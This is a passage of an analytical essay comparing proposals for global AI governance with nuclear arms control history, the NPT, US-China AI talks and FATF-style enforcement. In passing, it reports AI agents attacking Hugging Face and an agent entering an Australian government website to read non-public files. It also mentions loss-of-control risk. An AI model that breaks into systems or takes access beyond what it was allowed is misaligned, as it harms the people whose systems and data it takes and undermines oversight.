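where *k* measures how much it minds falling behind. Suppose two states would get 1 each without a treaty, and the treaty would bring A 3 and B 5. If *k* is 0, A signs. If *k* is 1.5, the treaty is worth 3 − 1.5 × 2 = 0 to A, which refuses a deal that would have tripled its own payoff. In the two-state race described earlier, a *k* of 1 raises the expected penalty needed to deter cheating from 1 to 5, since a lone racer now also values its lead over the other.

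Mearsheimer accepts that states cooperate. He thinks the superpowers were able to sign arms control agreements during the Cold War because the terms roughly matched the distribution of power and eased the fear of cheating. But in his view the strongest states write the rules to keep or increase their power, so the balance of power explains what happens and institutions add little. He treats NATO, the Western military alliance, as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. Resolution 1540 also fits his account, since it required the permanent members to give up little.

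### How well the premises hold

The claim that no authority stands above states is close to true of the UN, given the veto, and much less true inside the EU. Even where it is true, it doesn't prove that states won't cooperate. Robert Keohane, a leading defender of institutions, accepted that states are selfish and have no government above them, but argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that they would still build institutions to make cheating harder. Mearsheimer replies that this theory mostly covers trade and the environment, and that its own supporters expect less cooperation on security. If he is right, the ozone treaty is a poor guide to whether states will accept limits on weapons.

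States have arms and misjudge each other's plans, but how far this pushes them to race depends on the technology. Charles Glaser, himself a realist, argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that racing to arm can endanger a state by frightening its rival into building more. If each side can defend itself or retaliate whatever the other builds, a small lead brings little advantage and agreeing to a limit may be safer. Mearsheimer's argument is strongest for a technology that would let the leading state disarm all the others.

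The wish to survive can also lead a government to favour restraint. Fear of a rival's lead will make it race, but if it thinks the technology itself could escape control, it has a reason to want limits on everyone, including its own companies.

The fifth assumption treats a state as a single actor with a single plan, which poorly describes who develops AI. Chesterman (2025) points out in *Silicon Sovereigns* that industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models in Stanford University's AI index by 2022. A company may want to be first when its country would be better off waiting. Governments also have aims besides power. John Ruggie, a political scientist at Columbia University, replied to Mearsheimer in 1995 that American officials after 1945 had institutional goals for the UN, NATO and European unification, and pursued them against realist opposition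 at home.

A realist can answer that the institutions suited the state that founded them. This answer is hard to disprove, because joining and refusing both count as self-interest. A better test is a case in which one state has a large technological lead and offers to give it up.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it had about nine. That January the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose a system of control. The American ideas for this system came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The report recommended an international body that would own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, though the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan* notes that it did not propose to outlaw the weapons.

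Bernard Baruch, a financier and longtime presidential adviser, presented the official American plan on 14 June. His speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would survey and control the world's uranium and thorium. The authority would run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, spread those plants around the world, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could still operate research reactors and some power plants under licence.

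This division of work was meant to make inspection easier. Under a ban on weapons alone, an inspector who finds a uranium plant has to work out what its owner intends. If only the Authority may run such a plant, any other operator is in breach, whatever its intentions.

Baruch also wanted violators punished. He listed five offences, including possessing a bomb and interfering with the Authority, and asked for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to use its veto to protect a violator. He justified this by arguing that there would be little warning. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its own soil might need twelve months or less.

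The United States would disarm last. Governments would first agree on the Authority's charter. Control would then take effect in stages, and the United States would hand over information and national control as each stage required. It would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share everything it knew about producing atomic energy only after inspection was working and the penalties were in place.

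Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. It called for an agreement to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow. States would have had three months to destroy their bombs, and each would have punished violators under its own laws. The proposal included no international inspection.

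Each government wanted the other to take the risk during the changeover. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the United States was still armed. If Congress had then changed its mind, the United States would have kept its bombs and the Soviet Union would have had none. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs and then had to trust the Soviet Union, a closed country, not to build any.

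Many delegates doubted the plan from the start, applauding Baruch but privately calling the clause on the veto "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. When a reporter asked President Harry Truman about the veto on 20 June, he endorsed "all the provisions" of the plan (Truman Library transcript, 1946). Gromyko rejected the plan at a closed meeting on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, stresses that the new body would have decided by majority vote and that the majority was clearly American. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented further progress.

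Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the Baruch Plan. Dean Acheson, the American official whose name is on the original report, thought the fight over the veto pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rules. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. But Soviet records in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet bomb project was already well under way and produced a successful test in August 1949.

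The outcome supports Mearsheimer on cheating, since neither side could find an order of steps it trusted. It fits less well with the idea that a leading state never offers to give up its advantage, because Washington offered to put its own atomic industry under a body it could not veto. A realist would reply that the American monopoly was going to end anyway, and that American scientists would have kept their knowledge if the scheme had collapsed.

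### The Security Council session of September 2026

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the atom when he chaired a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first session on the safety of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI belonged on the Council's agenda because it gives more people the expertise for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, agreed that technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council".

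The heads of three AI companies spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported their proposals in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei wanted agreements narrow enough for every country to accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess models and verify each other's promises, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for shared standards for measuring capabilities and for fast reporting of incidents.

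Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, was more worried about power concentrating in a few companies and countries. He wanted developers to publish full records of what their agents do, and he favoured open-source tools, which anyone can use and modify. According to The Indian Express, he told the Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

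Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He said the government would encourage the technology and watch it through the Department of Justice. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also wanted people to call it "superintelligence" and said that whoever won superintelligence would win.

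Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that US policy was to talk about AI with other countries, but that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He suggested that the UN help governments share good practice and build their own expertise.

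Britain and France disagreed. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right". He promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a single set of global safety standards in 2027. Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls and that any international talks should proceed by consensus.

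China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and called for an early global framework. He also said every country had a right to choose its own AI suppliers, and he attacked exclusive technology clubs and the pursuit of "digital hegemony". Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he repeated much of this at another Council debate on 24 November, where he warned states against stretching the idea of national security. Little of what he proposed in either speech would slow China's own leading models, and several of his demands would ease American pressure on them.

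Mearsheimer would have expected most of these positions. The state that says it is ahead refused new limits, its main rival asked for access, and two permanent members with smaller AI industries wanted common rules. The American companies are the exception, because they are ahead but still asked for rules.

### The objection to a global regulator

Kratsios's speech to the Council also contained the second claim, the judgement: "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." AI changes quickly, and a diplomat in New York knows less about a new model than the people who trained it. Chesterman describes the difficulty with waiting to understand a technology, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become slow and expensive.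 Much of what Amodei and Altman proposed, such as common tests and incident reports, would help governments learn about AI.

Baruch had tried to solve the same problem by making his Authority the world's leading centre of atomic research. But people who think a global regulator would be too powerful fear exactly this kind of body, one that knows more than any government and controls the dangerous work itself. National rules at least let countries compare results and drop the rules that fail, and a worldwide rule would prevent that comparison. The objection is weaker against a ban on AI-designed biological weapons, which needs no powerful agency. The licensing of frontier models, which Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted, could need one if an international body issued the licences.

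The industry might also capture its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. On that view it is suspicious that the heads of leading laboratories want common standards, since a small rival would find the tests harder to afford. Bengio acknowledged at the session that many people think the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had confirmed the agents' dangerous behaviour. That is a good reply to doubts about the danger, but the companies could still have too much say over the standards. National regulators face the same problem. Chesterman says that government lawyers who tried to use existing competition and copyright law against technology companies were "hopelessly outgunned".

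Kratsios's best argument was about accountability. He said Americans' own representatives would regulate AI for them, and he told the other members, "You should do the same for your people." International rule-making does leave many people out. Chesterman cites a UN advisory body's finding that seven rich countries belonged to all of the prominent AI governance initiatives it examined, and more than a hundred belonged to none.

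But AI systems can do harm in countries whose voters have no say over them. On the day of the session, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and read non-public files. Australians cannot vote out the American officials who oversee OpenAI. A treaty also does not have to bypass national democracy, since the US Senate must approve one by a two-thirds vote before the president can ratify it.

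Chesterman writes that states outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing their advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. If he is right, the competition that makes a treaty unlikely will also limit the domestic rules that Kratsios recommends instead.

### American withdrawals

The Trump administration has applied its objection well beyond AI. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering the United States out of 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The list included the 1992 UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Separately, the United States left the World Health Organization on 22 January and the Paris climate agreement on 27 January. It is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of December.

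These exits show how easily a powerful state can end its obligations, and few of them required it to break a treaty. They are weaker evidence for Mearsheimer's theory, which is about security, because leaving a health agency gives the United States no obvious military lead over China, and domestic politics explains the choice at least as well. The United States kept its permanent seat on the Security Council and its membership of the IAEA, where it has a strong position and an interest in stopping others from getting nuclear weapons.

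Other powers can fill the gap. According to Xinhua, Fu told the Council that a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had promoted, now existed in Shanghai and was open to new members. If it grows while the United States stays outside, it will reflect the distribution of power, much as Mearsheimer expects, but it will also give China a way to set terms that American companies face abroad.

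### Is the race a choice?

Bengio replied most directly to the prediction. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He called it the product of the companies' own choices and added, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

A laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its competitors. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each system safe, but he called the problem "bigger than any one company", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

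Bengio's argument is stronger when applied to governments than to companies. Mearsheimer's first premise is that states have no authority above them, but companies do. The American government could impose the same testing rules on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once, so that none of them lost ground to another by obeying, and China could do the same with its own developers. Only the rivalry between the two countries would remain without an authority to control it.

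That rivalry might still stop Washington from acting, depending on how far ahead the United States is. If Trump is right that it leads by a lot, it could slow its companies for a while and stay ahead. If the lead is only a few months, even a short delay could end it, and an American president would want China to accept the same limits first.

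## The case that rules hold when the leading powers enforce them

A president who wants China to accept the same limits first is asking for a deal between two governments, and some scholars think international rules work because of such deals. They agree with Mearsheimer that institutions have little power of their own, but they think rules can still hold when the strongest states want them to, because those states can cut off loans, fuel, weapons and military protection to countries that break them.

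### Washington and Moscow as partners

The main example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It allows the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons, but requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections, but keeps the right to civilian nuclear technology.

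Scholars have described the NPT as a grand bargain, which most states accept because it suits them, or as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers keep everyone else out. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that it had to be both. Suppose thirty states could build a bomb and the superpowers could coerce only three of them. Coercion would fail if ten wanted the bomb, but if the bargain satisfied twenty-seven, the superpowers could coerce the other three. Their success would also reassure the twenty-seven that their neighbours would stay unarmed.

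The superpowers also had to work together, because a state that one of them threatened could otherwise turn to the other for help. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' willingness to cooperate to their early experience with allies that got the bomb. China, which Moscow had helped with its nuclear programme until 1959, became a rival. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966.

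The negotiations fit this account. The United States dropped a plan for a NATO fleet whose multinational crews would have shared control of nuclear missiles, which the Soviet Union saw as a way of arming West Germany. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty. After India tested a device in 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, the United States and the Soviet Union joined a group of suppliers that restricted nuclear exports. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a test in the Kalahari desert, and Western governments pressed South Africa until it abandoned the site. But South Africa continued its programme in secret and built six bombs, which it dismantled around 1990.

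### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1970 the Nixon administration told South Korea that it would withdraw one of its two army divisions there. President Park Chung Hee, who feared an attack from the North, started a secret nuclear weapons programme. His officials arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 but did not give up the plant. American officials then threatened to withhold loans for a South Korean power reactor, and the US ambassador warned that the whole partnership was at risk. Seoul cancelled the plant in January 1976. Some research seems to have continued until the early 1980s, when a new military ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, ended it because he wanted American support.

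Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 but still worked towards a bomb. It had a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium. In 1976 and 1977 the United States pressed Taiwan into promising not to separate plutonium, but Taiwan secretly resumed the work in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States in January 1988, and Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

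American pressure stopped Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme after its legal duty had failed to. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic assurance*, a study of American alliances, concludes that threats to allies have prevented less proliferation than analysts assume. An ally's economic or technological dependence on the United States worked better, and preventing a programme was easier than ending one. That fits South Korea, which needed American loans for its reactors. It also suggests that the method would be much weaker against North Korea or Iran, which depended on Washington for very little.

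Both governments could also back down without admitting anything, because reactors and plutonium plants have civilian uses. Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that this helps enforcement, because a government that has been caught is more likely to return to compliance if it can deny having cheated and so avoid punishment at home for giving in.

### What the superpowers accepted for themselves

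Nobody could cut off loans to the superpowers, and each could punish the other only by building more weapons. Their agreements with each other are therefore a harder test of whether rules hold when leading powers enforce them.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had wanted to include underground tests, but a small explosion could pass for an earthquake, and they could not agree on how many inspections each side would allow. The Americans asked for seven a year and the Soviets offered three. So they banned only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. The treaty is still in force, but both superpowers kept testing underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it.

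One of the two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. It held land-based launchers at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet, with separate ceilings for submarines. Satellites could count the launchers, and each side promised not to hide them or interfere with the other's satellites. The agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted several to each missile. The freeze expired in 1977, though both governments kept observing it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Senate did not approve the successor, SALT II, and President Reagan dropped its limits in 1986.

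The other 1972 agreement was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and later only one site. Negotiators limited defences because a country that expected to stop incoming missiles might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

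In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. For thirteen years, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Moscow had long refused such visits. One reason, given in Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), is that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal secrets that weaken a country's defences. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of violating it with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied, and had also complained that China was free to build the missiles that the treaty banned.

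New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but Trump called for a better treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister then said Moscow would stay within the old limits as long as Washington did.

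No new treaty has replaced New START. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The meeting produced only an agreement to keep talking, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times calls three-way arms negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

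These agreements held for as long as both sides preferred them to a renewed arms race, about thirty years for the ABM and INF treaties. Reciprocity could work because a violator needed years to build enough missiles to matter, and the other side usually found out before then. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, though the end of the Cold War explains much of that.

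### Trump, Xi and the incident channel

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, started formal talks in 2026. Trump and Xi discussed regulating AI in Beijing in May, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for the autumn as the first under Trump. When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The American and Chinese statements match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Trump refused to slow the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety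 channel* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, listed the aims of the dialogue before the next summit, in Shenzhen. The two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents, according to *Trump's Treasury Secretary* in Mint. At the summit on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

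Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would still have to decide which decisions count and how much human involvement is enough.

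The talks have produced a channel and some verbal understandings, but no binding rule. The closest Cold War parallel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped the two sides avoid accidents but did not limit any weapon. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

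### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei published a more ambitious plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), shortly before the September summit. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For this last step, Amodei proposed four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The third level, which he modeled on SALT, is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors.

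The comparison with arms control is weak on verification. Satellites could count missile silos, but, as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside the laboratories might be able to tell the difference, as the inspectors at Votkinsk could, but both countries would have to let them in. Anthropic has itself cited the INF Treaty as an example of verification, but added that such systems took decades to build and that "we don't have that long", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

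The terms also differ from SALT's. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and both sides made concessions. Amodei wants an agreement with China but also wants to keep it behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he supported coordination "while also holding the line on export controls", and rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He asked Congress to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

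China's foreign ministry called the September proposal "fearmongering", and NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should threaten to throttle China's progress to win an agreement that binds both countries. Under that approach, the United States can bargain with export controls, but not if it intends to keep them whatever China does.

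Some American critics expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank in Virginia, argues that American courts would make American companies obey while the Communist Party protected Chinese violators. It also argues that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. The first argument is a good reason to insist on inspections. The second fits poorly with China's attack in September on a proposal to slow down, though China may have been objecting to the export controls attached to it.

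### Can one side slow down alone?

The United States could probably slow down alone and stay ahead, according to an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk. If so, it would not need China's signature. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, judging by release dates. American laboratories have about sixteen times as much compute, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, according to an estimate by the Washington think tank IFP. The actual gap is smaller partly because Chinese companies learn from American models, for example by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. IFP thinks distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months.

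On these numbers, the effect of a slowdown depends on its form. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer for something to copy, so the gap might barely change. Limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the American lead, but the author doubts that they would eliminate it.

The release delay is the weaker safety measure, as the author acknowledges, because a laboratory can keep improving its models while it holds them back. The argument for a delay also depends on China continuing to copy American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new protections have cut the data that distillers take by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, China has already lost most of what a delay would take from it, and a delay would only narrow the American lead. Small delays are possible, since Anthropic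 postponed the initial training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to InfoCom.

A slowdown by the leader does not make the follower stop. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. The earlier race with a prize of 10 shows why fear can stop it. A state that races against a restrained rival gets 10, compared with 3 for holding back. If it thinks racing also carries a chance *c* of a disaster in which it would lose 20, it expects 10 − 20*c*. Once *c* exceeds 35%, that is less than 3, so its own fear deters it from racing as a penalty would.

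That makes the incident channel more useful than it looks. In a discussion titled *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggest that China's position could change as its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Reports of American accidents could have some of the same effect, if Beijing believed them.

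### Exemptions and exceptions

The strongest states usually exempt themselves from the rules they enforce. None of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has disarmed. A deal between the United States and China to keep advanced AI from other countries would be similarly unequal, since the two countries setting the limits would have the best models.

Enforcement has also followed the enforcers' interests. In the 1980s the United States sent weapons through Pakistan to Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet army. American law made aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying each year that it had no nuclear bomb, and presidents kept certifying this while Pakistan's programme advanced. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify it and the aid stopped. Israel never joined the NPT and has faced no comparable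 American pressure since 1969. In 2008 Washington persuaded the nuclear suppliers' group to lift its trade ban on India, which had stayed outside the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

Unequal rules can still work, and the NPT's membership grew for decades despite these complaints. But in Coe and Vaynman's theory, the powers have a practical reason to care about fairness, because they can coerce only a few states. Each government that decides the bargain is a fraud adds to the number they would have to coerce.

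Smaller states may also refuse to take sides. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 26 countries that want AI supply chains less dependent on China, while China's World AI Cooperation Organization has 37 members. According to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Pax Silica's declaration is non-binding, and Australia and Singapore kept talking to Beijing about AI within days of signing it. Countries that can buy from both sides are harder to coerce than Taiwan was.

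### What the institution adds

The bargain half of Coe and Vaynman's theory gives one reason to think that the powers need a treaty or an agency even if they do the enforcing themselves. Most states stay unarmed only if they are fairly sure that their neighbours will too, and a public promise with regular inspections gives them more assurance than a private understanding between Washington and Moscow.

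An international inspectorate is also less free to protect a friend. An American president could keep quiet about Pakistan, but IAEA inspectors who find an undeclared plant are supposed to report it to a board of many governments. However, if Pauly is right that governments back down more easily when they can deny everything, a public finding may make a quiet retreat like South Korea's harder.

The NPT also outlived the US-Soviet partnership that produced it. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and in 1995 the treaty's parties agreed to extend it indefinitely. Agreements between only the two superpowers had no other members to keep them going, and they ended when one side lost interest.

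The US-China channel on AI belongs to that second type, with no inspectors and no other parties. IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying limits. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification methods together, work that could continue if Washington and Beijing stopped talking.

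## The case for enforcement through trade and finance

Countries other than the United States and China could help with enforcement as well as verification. They buy AI services, host data centres and make some of the machines that chip factories need, so they could refuse to trade with a country that lets its developers ignore safety rules. The Montreal Protocol put this kind of pressure on countries that had not joined, through trade limits written into the treaty. Some international bodies apply pressure without such limits. They set standards, judge whether each government applies them to its own companies, and publish the result. Other governments, banks and customers then decide how to treat a country that fails.

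Enforcement through trade and finance is attractive because nobody has to vote for a punishment. A Security Council veto can block UN sanctions, but a bank in Frankfurt can still drop a customer it considers risky.

### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, relies on this method more than any other body. Trager (2026), an Oxford researcher who wants to copy the FATF for AI, writes that it began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration, not a treaty. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. The standards are forty recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to check who their customers are. They are soft law, binding only where a government has written them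 into its own legislation.

FATF then checks each country through a "mutual evaluation". Officials from other governments read its laws, visit it and mark how well its rules match the forty recommendations and how well the system works on eleven measures. All the members discuss the report before adopting it. A country with very poor marks usually gets about a year to improve before FATF considers listing it.

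FATF keeps a grey list and a black list. A country on the grey list has promised to fix its weaknesses by agreed dates while FATF monitors it more closely, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). The black list is for the most serious cases, and in October 2026 it named Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial dealings with them. For Myanmar it asks only that banks make extra checks, for instance on where a customer's money comes from. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) points out that grey listing does not require extra checks on every customer, and that American banks' legal duties come from American law.

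Banks often go further than the rules require. Trager writes that a bank that mishandles a risky client can face an enormous fine and lose the partners it needs to make payments in dollars, so it may leave the country instead. TD Bank, a Canadian bank, paid about $3.1 billion in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions on time in the United States, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). If a bank had a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a penalty each year, its expected loss would be $3.1 million a year, which could easily be more than it earns in a small country.

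Côte d'Ivoire went through the whole process in two years. FATF put it on the grey list in October 2024, and the government agreed to a plan covering bank supervision, investigations and information sharing. It made company ownership easier to trace and prosecuted more cases. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and sent a team to check, and in October it took the country off the list. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) adds that removal does not guarantee cheaper loans or more foreign investment.

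### What a listing costs

In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey listing cut the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using machine learning to choose which economic conditions to control for. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) studied payment messages between banks and found that the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10% after it was grey-listed, while the number it sent did not change.

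Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro (2017), however, compared capital flows in more than a hundred countries and found no sign that FATF listing reduced them. The effect is hard to measure in any such study because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors may already be avoiding. The 7.6% figure also seems too large to apply to every country, since some lists have included economies with little foreign investment to lose. Governments can still fear being listed without an exact estimate of the harm.

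The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) found that countries FATF had listed outlawed terrorist financing sooner than others did, and she attributed this largely to pressure from banks and investors. This is good evidence of compliance but weaker evidence of effectiveness, because a new law can get a country off the list without making life much harder for criminals.

### Laws and conduct

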